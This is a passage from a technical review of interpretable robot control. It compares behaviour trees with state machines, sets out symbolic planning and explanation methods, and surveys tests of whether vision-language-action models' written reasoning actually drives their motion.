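| Edits to add recharging | 6 | 26 |

With one cube, the change takes the same amount of work in both forms. With five, the state machine needs a new state and 25 new transitions. The code of every existing state also needs its own battery check, and if a developer forgets one, the robot will not respond to a low battery in that state. In the tree, the developer adds the recharging branch to the left of the existing task, so that each tick reaches it first, and leaves the other nodes unchanged. To give an emergency stop priority over recharging, the developer only has to put its branch to the left of the recharging branch.

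The case for trees is weaker on readability. Iovino and colleagues measured readability by counting graphical elements and did not ask people to read the diagrams. The state machine had fewer elements on both tasks, with 24 to the tree's 27 for one cube and 114 to the tree's 153 for five. The tree had fewer on the five-cube task only if the count excludes its links, which carry no conditions.

They do expect operators to find a state machine more intuitive at first, because the current state limits what can come next. In a tree, any tick may interrupt the current action and start one in a distant branch, so operators need more training. A display that colours running nodes yellow, successful ones green and failed ones red makes this easier to follow. A developer can also collapse a branch of a large tree into one box, which is difficult in a state machine whose arrows cross between groups.

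A nested state machine can imitate a tree exactly, and it is then just as easy to change locally. However, Iovino and colleagues estimate that it needs about 36 graphical elements for each action, compared with about 7 in the tree. They recommend state machines for short tasks in controlled surroundings and trees for programs that people will later modify or reuse. Both forms produced similar behaviour in simulation and on a physical ABB robot, so the choice mainly affects the people who maintain the program.

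### What developers do in real robot code

Ghzouli and colleagues studied how developers use the two forms by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for projects built with four libraries for ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. After removing copies, coursework and tutorials, they had 2,507 state machines from 620 projects and 658 behaviour trees from 169. They analysed 75 of each, from 43 projects in all.

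Most of the diagrams were small. The state machines had nine states on average, and only 14 of the 75 contained nested machines. The trees averaged 26 nodes and a depth of five. More than half of the trees' control nodes were sequences, and about a fifth were fallbacks. Ghzouli and colleagues found trees of this size easy to navigate, but they based this on their own experience of reading them.

The diagrams left out much of the behaviour, because the code inside each custom node determines what "Grasp cup" or "Cup in hand?" does, and the graphical tools can't display that code. The tools also seem to influence what developers put in the tree. Decorators made up 19% of control nodes in BehaviorTree.CPP, a library with a graphical editor, but 6% in PyTrees_ros, which has none. Ghzouli and colleagues suspect that PyTrees_ros developers write their loops and retries directly in Python, where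 they don't appear in the tree. Displaying a PyTrees_ros tree can also require a working simulation of the robot, or the robot itself.

The nodes also share data through a blackboard, a common store that any node can read or overwrite. As trees grew, developers ran into name clashes and accidental overwrites. For example, if the driving skill and the search skill both store a position under the name "target", the hand may reach for the wrong point even though the tree is unchanged. The libraries have since added ways to restrict which nodes can use which data.

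Developers had also reused a task by copying it and editing the copy in 48% of the trees and 29% of the state machines. A developer who adds the missing "Cup in hand?" check to one copy must also find and correct the others.

Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) studied developers' experience with behaviour trees in *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, a preprint under review. One of the researchers spent three months introducing the trees to a team at an automotive company, and the group then surveyed 34 practitioners from industry and universities. Participants said that trees made the robot's decisions clearer and helped them talk to colleagues, including non-technical ones, but they had mixed views on how well trees scale. These reports of experience don't establish how quickly or accurately people find faults with a tree.

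The respondents also did not agree on how much behaviour to put in a single node, and recommended trial and error. For the cup task, a single node called "Fetch cup" would hide the steps an operator needs to see, while a node for every finger movement would make the important steps hard to find. Libraries also give control nodes different rules, so a person reading an unfamiliar tree has to find out, for instance, whether its sequences have memory.

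### What a skill should declare and report

How much an engineer can learn from either kind of diagram depends on what each skill declares in advance and reports afterwards. A declaration for grasping a cup 7 cm wide might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The hand is open and empty, and a camera has measured the cup's position in the last 5 seconds |
| Expected effect | The fingers stop 6 to 8 cm apart and feel resistance |
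| Time limit | 6 seconds |
| Failure codes | position too old, hand off target, closed empty, timed out |

These entries help an engineer distinguish the possible causes of the 6 cm error. If the stored position is out of date, the skill stops before the arm moves and returns "position too old". If the shoulder sags, the measured hand position is 6 cm from its target and the skill returns "hand off target". If the reach is too slow, the skill returns "timed out". If a learned policy reaches too low, there may be no target position to compare the measurement with. The skill then returns "closed empty", and the engineer knows to check the policy or the camera but can't tell from the code what went wrong inside the policy.

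Declared effects also help build the tree. In Iovino and colleagues' method, a program starts from the goal and finds an action whose effect achieves it. It then adds actions that satisfy that action's preconditions, and repeats this until every precondition is satisfied. Each action therefore has a stated reason for its place in the tree. But if the declared effect of grasping is "fingers closed" when it should be "cup in hand", the program will build a tree with the same flaw as the one without the check.

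The three statuses of a behaviour tree can't carry failure codes. The driving skill in Iovino and colleagues' tests returns running until navigation ends, then success if the robot is at its goal and failure if not, so a blocked corridor and a navigation fault would both appear as failure. SMACH and FlexBe, the two state-machine libraries in the 2022 study by Ghzouli and colleagues, require each state to list its possible outcomes. Developers name these outcomes, so they can give "blocked" and "lost" separate arrows. In a tree, they have to record the failure code in a log or on the blackboard. But because every branch connects to the rest of the tree through the same three statuses, developers can move branches easily.

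A separate check helps only if it uses different evidence from the skill. If the skill and the "Cup in hand?" check both test whether the fingers have closed, the check will pass on an empty hand, and its box will look the same as the box for a check that measures the gap between the fingers. Retries can also hide a fault. The pick-and-place tree in the 2026 preprint by Ghzouli and colleagues allows three attempts to pick up an object. If a worn gripper starts to need all three every time, the tree still returns success, so the record should include the number of attempts. Programs that generate explanations from behaviour trees can also use such details.

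### Learned sequencing with visible states or subgoals

Writing every condition by hand is difficult for a task such as driving in traffic. In *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller*, Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues trained a network to act as a state machine. One part of the network turns a coloured overhead map of the road into a list of features, which may respond to lane edges or other vehicles. Each feature has a learned table of transition strengths between a small number of states. The controller adds up these tables, weighted by the features' values, and converts the sum into a probability for each transition.

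For example, suppose the controller has states A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the current image gives A a 50% chance of staying in A and B a 90% chance of staying in B, the new probability of A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and that of B is 0.58. Further layers convert these probabilities into two numbers, α and β, for a formula that moves the car towards a target point travelling along its lane:

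acceleration = α × (β × (target − position) − speed)

This is the same kind of law as the one for the robot's shoulder, with αβ as the stiffness and α as the damping. The learned states therefore set how aggressively the car follows its target, rather than selecting skills such as "turn left". Because the controller blends all the states according to their probabilities, an operator often can't identify one as the current state.

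Li and colleagues trained the controller on 650 driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset and tested it on 200 others. In the tests, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. The controller's distance from the human drivers' paths was 5.87, compared with 14.25 to 25.30 for three other learned planners. It came close to other vehicles in 16.2% of cases, compared with 19.0% for the human drivers and 11.0% for a plain image network.

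The researchers' evidence for interpretability is their own reading of a few runs, with maps of the image regions associated with each state. When cars cut in on a roundabout, probability moved from a state linked to the road's edge to one linked to other vehicles. In a left turn close to the edge, α and β dropped and the car slowed a little. The researchers did not test whether these displays help drivers or engineers.

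The labels are also unstable. In the roundabout run, Li and colleagues link the "other vehicles" state to the road's edge too, and in the left turn they link three different states to the edge. They acknowledge that a state may have no clear meaning for people. Increasing the number of states from 3 to 12 made the driving more like a human's. They expect it to make the states harder to explain, but they did not measure this. The training method may contribute, because it starts each example from a random or uniform mix of states, so the network isn't trained to continue from the state it was in a moment earlier.

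In manipulation tasks, a learned upper level can express its decisions as positions. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) trained one network to choose subgoals, which are intermediate positions for an object, and another to move the robot so that the object reaches them. At first, the subgoals were random points near the object's current position, which made them easy to reach. The program then learned from failed attempts by treating the position the object had reached as if it had been the goal. The last subgoal in each attempt was the real goal.

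Beyret and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: pushing a cube across a table with an arm, lifting one with an arm, and turning one in a robotic hand. On the two arm tasks, it learned about as fast as an existing method that doesn't use subgoals. In the arm examples they present, the subgoal appears as a green dot about halfway between the cube and its destination. They also divided the table into a grid and plotted how highly the upper network rated each square as a subgoal. After one round of training, the ratings were nearly equal everywhere. By the end of training, a clear region of high ratings had formed between the cube and the goal.

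On the cup task, a display like this would help locate the fault. A dot 6 cm below the cup would suggest a fault in the upper network, while a dot on the cup with the hand 6 cm below it would suggest a fault in the lower one. The grid would show which other positions the upper network rated highly, but not what in the image led to those ratings. A policy that writes its subtask in words, as π0.5 does, gives an operator a similar clue but not the exact position.

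Beyret and colleagues judged the subgoals and grids by eye, without test participants or a physical robot. One of their examples suggests that a user study would need to examine how operators interpret the subgoals. While turning the cube, the hand ran out of time before reaching the displayed subgoal, and the display moved on to the final orientation. The hand had still turned the cube far enough for the subgoal to be useful, and it then reached the goal. An operator who took the subgoal as a prediction of the cube's next position would have been wrong, and might have stopped a robot that was about to succeed.

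## How can planning be kept understandable?

If a planner works from written facts and rules, a person can check each step of a plan and find out what would have happened with a different plan. Planners built on language models produce plans in ordinary sentences, but those sentences may have little influence on how the robot moves.

### Facts, actions and search

A symbolic planner needs a list of facts about the current situation, a list of actions the robot can take, and a goal. Like a declared skill, each action has preconditions and effects. Here the effects are changes to the list of facts.

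Suppose the rack in the cup task has two hooks, one 6 cm above the other. According to the planner's stored facts, the robot is at its starting point, its hand is empty, and the cup is on the lower hook. The goal is for the robot to be back at its starting point with the cup in its hand. Two actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from one place to another | The robot is at the first place | The robot is at the second place and no longer at the first |
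| Take the cup from a hook | The robot is at the rack, its hand is empty, and the cup is on that hook | The cup is in the hand and no longer on the hook |

The planner looks for actions whose preconditions hold, applies their effects to a copy of the facts, and repeats this until the copy satisfies the goal. Here it finds three steps: drive to the rack, take the cup from the lower hook, and drive back. Larger problems need a more selective search, because ten possible actions at every step make ten billion sequences of ten actions. Planners therefore estimate how far each set of facts is from the goal and explore the most promising sets first.

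A person can check a finished plan without the record of the search that produced it, which is usually too long to read. They can go through the steps in order and see whether each step's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it. They can also see that the robot drives to the rack because it must be there to take the cup.

Suppose somebody has moved the cup to the upper hook since the robot last looked. The plan still passes every check, because the checks use the stored facts. The robot carries out the plan correctly and closes its hand 6 cm below the cup.

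### Asking why the robot didn't do something else

People often question a plan by naming an alternative, such as asking why the robot chose the lower hook and not the upper one. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer such questions by turning the alternative into an extra requirement, such as "the plan must include this action" or "this action must come before that one". The planner solves the changed problem, and the person compares the new plan with the original.

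Suppose the robot reaches the rack through a corridor in 20 seconds, and the operator asks why it didn't go through the lobby. The program makes a new plan that must go through the lobby, finds that the drive would take 35 seconds, and answers that the lobby route is 15 seconds longer. Many planners stop at the first acceptable plan, so the alternative the operator asks about is sometimes faster than the original plan.

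If the operator asks about the upper hook, the planner finds no plan, because the cup must be on that hook before the robot can take it, and no action can put it there. A program that reports this unmet precondition shows the operator which fact is wrong.

The wording of the requirement matters, though. If the robot could also hang up cups, the planner could satisfy the same requirement by taking the cup from the lower hook, hanging it on the upper one and taking it down again. That plan includes the requested action but does not answer the question.

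### Correcting the person's picture of the robot

A plan can also look strange because the person and the planner have different information. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) address this problem with a method they call model reconciliation. A program takes the planner's facts and actions, along with an estimate of what the person believes about them. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's version that would make the robot's plan the best one under that version too.

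For example, an operator expects the robot to use the corridor, but it drives through the lobby. The planner's facts differ from the operator's in ten ways, including the battery level, the position of another robot, and a locked corridor door. The program tries each correction alone, then in pairs, and so on, for up to 1,024 combinations. Here it only needs to tell the operator that the corridor door is locked, because the other nine differences don't explain the route.

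A very short explanation may stop holding once the operator learns more. If they later learn that the robot can open that door, going through the lobby will seem strange again until they also learn that opening the door takes a minute. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation, which still holds whatever else the operator learns from the planner's model.

The method depends on a good estimate of what the person believes, and it treats the planner's facts as correct. In the cup task, if the planner wrongly places the cup on the lower hook, the program would "correct" an operator who rightly thinks it is on the upper hook. An operator standing at the rack would notice the error at once, but one in another building might accept it.

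### When a step has no feasible motion

A plan can satisfy every precondition and still fail because the arm can't make the movement. *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots* (Karia, Nagpal et al., 2024) describes the general problem in JEDAI.Ed, a teaching program in which students assemble a plan from blocks and a second planner computes the joint movements. When a step can't be turned into movements, the student needs a reason in terms of the blocks, for example, that the robot can't pick up the coffee cup because it is already holding a water bottle.

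The water bottle breaks a written precondition, so a program can find that reason by checking the facts. A blocked movement is harder to explain. Suppose a jug stands in front of the cup. The motion planner tests thousands of arm positions and rejects them all, but a list of those positions wouldn't show an operator what the problem is. A program can instead repeat the search, removing a different object from the geometric model each time. If it finds a path with the jug removed, it adds the fact "the jug blocks the cup". The operator can read this fact, and the symbolic planner can use it to add a step that moves the jug.

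When a motion planner fails, its error message has to distinguish between a movement that is impossible and one that the planner didn't find. Many planners try arm positions at random and stop at a time limit. If a planner stops this way, "no path found in 10 seconds" is accurate, but "the cup is out of reach" may be false.

JEDAI.Ed uses a language model only to phrase reasons that its plan checkers have produced, which limits the risk of made-up reasons. In a study with 42 university students, those using JEDAI.Ed rated its error explanations 3.38 on average, compared with 2.42 for an older version of the program. The two versions also had different interfaces, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference in ratings.

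### Plans written by language models

A language model can propose steps for a task without anyone first writing down their preconditions and effects. This saves a lot of work, but the earlier methods depend on those descriptions. An operator can still ask the model why it didn't choose the upper hook, but no rule ensures that the answer reflects how the model made the choice.

Designers can still give the planner's text a specific function. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) place a VLM above a VLA. At each decision, the VLM uses the task, the current image and its previous notes to write updated notes and a short subtask. The VLA receives the images and the subtask, but not the notes.

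In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without the notes, the policy π0.5 went straight from picking up the radio to putting it down. With them, its next subtask after the pickup was to press the button. The average share of completed stages rose from 30% to 40% on this task and from 41.7% to 63.9% when sorting a package. On a physical robot, the success rate rose from 50% to 55% at each of three of the four stages, which is one more success in 20 trials. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

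The log also helps to locate faults, as Beyret and colleagues' displayed subgoals do. Even with the notes, the robot pressed the button in only 10% of attempts. When the subtask is correct but the robot misses the button, the fault is probably in the VLA.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, extended the use of text to the robot's movements. Their policy writes a subtask, then a direction such as "move down and slightly forward", then the distances the hand should move. An engineer can easily spot a mismatch, such as an upward distance after the words "move down". But even when the direction and the distances agree, the network may have chosen both from the camera image, without the direction affecting the distances.

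Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning. A policy's text can have either quality without the other. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) suggests one way reasoning can improve performance without being faithful: learning to write it can improve what a network learns about a task, which may help the network later even if its motions don't depend on the words it writes.

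### How to test written reasoning

Researchers can test whether the text a policy writes affects its motion by changing that text just before the network computes the motion. Suppose a policy writes "the cup is on the lower hook" and reaches for that hook. A researcher replaces "lower" with "upper", keeps the image and the instruction the same, and measures where the hand goes. If it still goes to the lower hook, that sentence did not determine the reach.

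A change in the motion is not enough, because networks can react to any unfamiliar string of words. A careful test therefore includes several controls:

- Put the policy's own text back unchanged, to make sure that the editing method has no effect of its own.
- Reword the text without changing its meaning, to measure the effect of wording alone.
- Shuffle the words or insert nonsense, to see whether meaningless text has the same effect.
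- Check that the motion changes in the direction that the new text implies, and not just that it changes.

Even a text that passes may be incomplete. For example, the hand's movement might depend on both the word "upper" and a shadow that isn't in the text.

### Results from robot arms

DeepThinkVLA, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm, writes a few sentences about the scene and the next step before each set of ten movements. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that such reasoning gives little protection against changed conditions if the policy learns it only by imitation. When the simulated dynamics changed, success fell by 32.0 percentage points for the policy trained this way and by 31.6 for one that wrote nothing. The designers therefore added reinforcement learning, with rewards for completed tasks, to tie the text to the outcome. Two groups tested the policy in 2026 and reached different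 conclusions.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the text did affect the arm. They used ten tasks set in one scene, where the camera image can't reveal which task the robot should do. A program replaced object names throughout a text, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes for each combination:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
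|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, inserting correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. Success was still 38 points below the runs with no errors, though the team had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The inserted text also reached the network in a slightly different format from the policy's own text, and the team checked the effect of this on only one movement.

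Trinh and colleagues also report earlier evidence that people can correct a robot this way. When Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite another policy's reasoning, the policy's success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, kept the instruction correct and replaced the reasoning in the same 100 episodes each time:

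| Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| False about whether the hand holds the object | 87% |
| Wrong object names | 87% |
| Wrong positions | 88% |
| Opposite actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the policy's own text was statistically significant. The edits changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text described. Karnik and colleagues also examined the policy's unedited reasoning in 1,509 episodes of a harder test. When the text included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed within 2 mm of their position in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because a hand still approaching an object has no reason to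 close yet, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues found the largest effect where only language could identify the task. On three other groups of tasks, where the scene revealed more about the goal, swapping object names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed effects of about that size, since their 95% interval for wrong object names runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. The policy seems to use the object names in its reasoning when it can't get the goal from the image, and to make little use of the rest of the reasoning. An operator could perhaps redirect this arm by changing "stove" to "bowl", but shouldn't expect adding "release" to make it open its hand.

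### Results from driving models

Researchers have run more of these tests on driving models, with equally mixed results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of three models in a driving simulator. Putting each model's own text back changed nothing in all 24 checks.

Alpamayo 1.5 adjusted its plans to match the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next 2 seconds by 0.39 m on average, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers kept inserting the text about the stopped car, the vehicle had covered 20.1 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds. An older version, Alpamayo R1, showed effects three to five times weaker.

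Another model, ORION, responded to text but not to its meaning. Text from a moment when it had braked shortened the distance it planned to travel over 3 seconds by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 m. Yet ORION's reasoning matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's did, so an engineer who only compared the words with the motion would have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo.

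Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then built a program that scores whether the scene, the description, the justification, the decision and the path fit together. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

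Karnik and colleagues found that better reasoning could make Alpamayo 1.5 drive better. As the model writes its reasoning, their program predicts whether that reasoning will be correct and, if not, steers the model towards better wording. The share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 drives, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

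Other studies found that the reasoning had much less influence on the path. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), removing the reasoning left Alpamayo 1.5's path almost unchanged, and no version of the test showed a measurable effect. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models, including both versions of Alpamayo, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. After subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording, they found that changes in meaning moved the paths only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. They also erased objects mentioned in the reasoning from the camera images and reran the models. Overall, they concluded that the reasoning was only weakly tied to the driving.

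Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements. Blanking the cameras is so drastic that a shift of 0.39 m could be statistically clear and still look small beside its effect. Nguyen and colleagues also used a simulator that looks unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text, and they treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits. The text probably has some influence, since collisions fell. How much it matters in ordinary traffic is still unclear, and the contrast with ORION means engineers have to test each model separately.

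Engineers can also make a robot follow its written plan, instead of only testing whether it does. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the gap between a policy's written plan and the outcome of its movements. Karnik and colleagues describe a method that keeps the plan fixed and selects, from several candidate movements, those that follow it. This makes the plan a better guide to what the robot will do, although it doesn't explain why the policy wrote that plan.

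### What a readable plan cannot show

A plan can be valid, readable and faithful but still wrong about the world. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, DeepThinkVLA generated reasoning that the robot was holding a moka pot and should place it on the stove, but the gripper was empty. Only 69.3% of the model's statements about what the gripper was holding were correct. The researchers collected scenes in which the model's answers contradicted each other, so its usual accuracy may be higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' pedestrian scenes, ORION described things that weren't there 60% to 72% of the time.

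Symbolic planners have the same weakness, because an entry such as "the cup is on the lower hook" looks the same in the list of facts whether it is true or false. Forcing the planner to use the upper hook shows the operator which entry rules that hook out, but not whether the entry is correct. A language-model planner might write "the cup is on the lower hook, so reach there", and an editing test might confirm that this sentence determined the reach. If the cup were actually on the upper hook, the explanation would still be faithful, but the hand would close 6 cm below the cup.

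Someone has to compare the fact with evidence from outside the plan to find the error. An age limit like the one in the grasping skill catches outdated facts. But if the vision system assigned the cup to the wrong hook one second ago, the fact will look up to date, and the operator will need the camera image to see the mistake.

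## What should pass between levels so that a decision can be followed?

A robot's decisions can be impossible to follow even when each level is easy to understand, if the messages between levels are unclear. Suppose a planner stores a cup's height as 94 cm above the robot's base plate and sends only the number 94 to the arm controller. The controller measures heights from the floor, which is 6 cm below the base plate. An engineer who inspects the planner finds the correct height, and one who inspects the controller finds that it moved the hand to the height it received. The hand still closes 6 cm below the cup, because the message didn't include the point the height was measured from.

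To follow a decision across an interface, a person has to read the message and check it against what the robot did. Ideally, they can also change the message to see whether the behaviour changes. If the lower level receives other inputs, such as the user's original request, its motion may depend on those and not on the message in the log.

### A path down and an error up

In the layered-control theory of Matni and colleagues, levels interact only through well-defined interfaces. The theory also gives a reason for pairing the planned path sent down with the tracking error sent back up.

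Matni and colleagues start with one large problem, which is to find a rule for the motors that completes the task, obeys the robot's physics and stays within its limits. To divide this problem among levels, they write some quantities twice. The path, for example, can appear as both the planned path r and the path x that the robot takes. In the undivided problem, r and x must be equal at every moment, but the divided version lets them differ. The planner chooses r, the controller acts to keep x close to it, and the tracking error r − x measures the difference between the two paths.

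The running example is a small wheeled robot that has to visit a circle in the middle of a square area and then the upper right corner. The top level treats the area as a 14 by 14 grid and chooses moves between neighbouring squares. The level below turns these moves into a smooth path, and the controller drives the wheels along it. A person can overlay the squares, the planned path and the driven path to see where they diverge.

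The derivation assumes a perfect model and no disturbances, and Matni and colleagues call handling uncertainty an important open problem. Engineers therefore have to work out for themselves how large the tracking error may become on a real arm.

### A contract for the reach

Engineers can turn the tracking error into a contract, which states what a level guarantees and under which conditions. For the arm that reaches for the cup, it could read:

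- The planner sends positions of the hand in centimetres above the floor, and the path moves at no more than 5 cm/s.
- The gripper's mass is within 0.14 kg of the mass in the controller's model.
- Under these conditions, the hand stays within 2 cm of the path.

The numbers come from the shoulder controller, with Kp = 50, Kd = 10 and no integral term. With the arm horizontal and the hand 0.6 m from the shoulder, a speed of 5 cm/s is 0.083 radians per second, so the damping term opposes the motion with 0.83 N·m. An unmodelled mass of 0.14 kg adds another 0.83 N·m. The joint must lag by 1.67 / 50 = 0.033 radians for the controller to supply both torques, which puts the hand 2 cm from its path.

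The planner keeps the path at least 3 cm from the shelves. If the controller meets its guarantee, the hand always has 1 cm to spare, which allows for a small error in the shelves' measured positions.

Suppose the hand closes 6 cm below the cup. The system has recorded the planned path and the measured hand position, and a camera shows where the cup is.

| Fault | Hand's distance from the path | Where the path ends | Level in breach |
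|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper is 0.85 kg too heavy | 6 cm | At the cup | Motor control |
| Stored cup position is out of date | Under 2 cm | 6 cm below the cup | Planning |
| Hand closes before the reach is complete | Under 2 cm | At the cup, but the hand is still on its way | Skill sequencing |
| Learned policy aims too low | Under 2 cm | 6 cm below the cup | The learned policy |

The second and fourth rows differ in the position the planner sent down. If that position matches the cup's and the path still ends too low, the error is in the policy.

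With the heavy gripper, the controller can detect the breach before the fingers close. The drop grows with the square of the hand's distance from the shoulder and passes 2 cm when the arm has extended to about 35 cm. The controller can stop there and report an error. An engineer then checks the contract's conditions and finds that a technician broke the mass condition.

A contract covers only what the sensors measure. If a bracket bends between the shoulder's angle sensor and the arm, the reported error stays near zero while the hand hangs low. The errors that the contracts allow must also sum to no more than the task tolerates. If the camera locates the cup to within 1.5 cm and the hand may be off by 2 cm, the total error can reach 3.5 cm, and fingers that tolerate only 3 cm will sometimes miss even though every level has met its contract.

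The planned position must also be where the hand is supposed to go. If a policy has learned to aim 6 cm too high to compensate for a sagging arm, the position it plans will be wrong on every successful grasp.

### Words

A VLM planner usually sends words to the level below. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) places a VLM above the VLA π0. The VLM receives the user's request and the camera images, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". π0 receives that command, the images and the joint positions, and generates the next motions. The VLM writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user speaks.

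π0 never receives the user's request. If someone asks for a sandwich without tomatoes, that wish can reach the arm only through the commands. A log entry of "pick up the tomato" therefore points to the VLM, while an entry of "pick up the lettuce" followed by a hand on the tomato points to π0. The separation isn't complete, because both networks see the camera images and π0 may react to something in them.

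The VLM can also write a reply to the user in the same output as the command. The software speaks the reply aloud and removes it from the output before passing the command to π0. An engineer can compare the reply with the command and would notice if the robot promised to leave the cup alone while the command was to pick it up.

π0.5 does both jobs with a single model, and its written subtasks are as easy to read as Hi Robot's commands. But retraining the model to write better subtasks can also change how the arm moves, and an engineer can't swap in a different planner and leave the rest alone.

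*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes a more structured message. A language model divides a task into segments, each with a category (navigation or manipulation), a description in words and a completion criterion. Navigation segments also have a target location. For the cup, a segment might be "manipulation; take the cup from the upper hook; complete when the cup is off the hook and in the hand". An engineer can use the criterion to check whether the lower level did what the plan required.

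### Points and paths in the image

Words rarely specify a place to within a few centimetres, and VLMs are bad at producing the three-dimensional coordinates that would. In the tests in *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), VLMs that chose gripper positions directly failed in most episodes, and using a stronger model with more reasoning did not solve the problem. Sending a VLA subgoals in words worked far more often, and marking the target as a point on the camera image helped further. The VLM can also write code that gets 3D positions from object detectors and depth measurements. In altered test scenes, Opus did better with this method than by calling the VLA, but two other VLMs did not.

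*VP-VLA* (2026) builds its whole interface on marks in the image. Its planner splits the task into subtasks and marks the image to show where the robot should interact and which spatial limits apply. A faster controller then follows these marks. A person can see at once whether a mark is on the cup or below it.

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) combines words with a drawn path to guide a wheeled-legged robot through a city. Every 2 seconds, a VLM reads directions from a web map, a satellite picture and recent camera images, and chooses a command such as "cross the road to the left". A second model draws the path for that command as ten points in the camera image. The software converts the points to positions on the ground, and a navigation policy follows them while avoiding obstacles.

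Because the messages are readable, the team could replace one level and keep the others. The system succeeded in 83.3% of 30 simulated runs. When a program that knew the true route issued the commands, success rose to 90.0%. That is only two more runs, so the lower levels probably caused some of the failures too. On a real route of 1.37 km, an operator corrected the robot twice by replacing its command with words such as "continue straight along the path", without steering it by hand.

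Leaving out coordinates also stopped some errors from spreading. On another route, the robot's position estimate drifted up to 12.7 m from the planned route near a crossing, but the robot still used the zebra crossing because the path came from the camera image. This could also help with the cup. If the planner sends "grasp the cup" and the lower level finds the cup with its own camera, a 6 cm error in the stored height isn't passed to the hand.

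### Predicted images

A planner can also send pictures of how the scene should look later. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, trained a video model to produce a short series of such images and a small policy to move the robot towards them. They trained the two separately, and the planner passes only the images to the policy. But the policy also receives the user's instruction, so it could act on that when an image is unclear.

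To create training examples, a program selected frames from videos of earlier demonstrations. It measured how easily the robot could get from one frame to another by averaging γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps needed. With γ = 0.95, a frame 10 steps away scores 0.60, one 50 steps away scores 0.08, and one the robot never reaches scores 0. The program favoured sequences of frames that were easy to reach from one another, were reasonably spaced, and ended close to the goal.

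Gao and colleagues then compared different messages while keeping the same kind of low-level policy:

| Message from the planner | Pushing a T-shaped block | Ten longer simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Words | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| Continuous video | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Evenly spaced images | 72.0% | 82.4% |
| Selected images | 86.0% | 91.2% |

The table shows success rates. The rates for the selected images come from 50 episodes. Instructions in words did poorly, perhaps because they were too imprecise. In the block task, for example, "Rotate the T and then move it into place" doesn't specify where the robot should touch the block or in which direction it should push.

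A person can check an image by comparing it with what the camera later records. In one test, Gao and colleagues counted a subgoal as reached if the relevant objects came within 5 cm of their pictured places. But a convincing image can still show something that can't happen. For example, blocks vanished or changed shape in the continuous videos. On a physical robot with two arms, the selected images led to success in 40% to 65% of attempts, depending on the task.

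### Latent vectors compared with the rest

The fourth interface is a latent vector, a list of numbers that two networks have learned to exchange. Engineers can store every number exactly, but the numbers have no units and no agreed meaning.

| Interface | What a person can read | How a person can check it | How a person can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The intended step | With a separate test, such as whether the cup is in the hand | Type another command |
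| Points and paths in the image | The intended place, but not its depth | Measure the distance between the mark, the object and the hand | Click on another point |
| Predicted images | The intended scene | Compare with a later camera image, within a stated tolerance | Generate several and choose one; editing by hand is difficult |
| Latent vectors | Nothing directly | Compare with vectors from other runs | Copy in a vector from another run and observe the effect |

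A designer can pass both words and points between levels. Words suit an operator who needs to step in quickly, while points are better for finding a 6 cm error.

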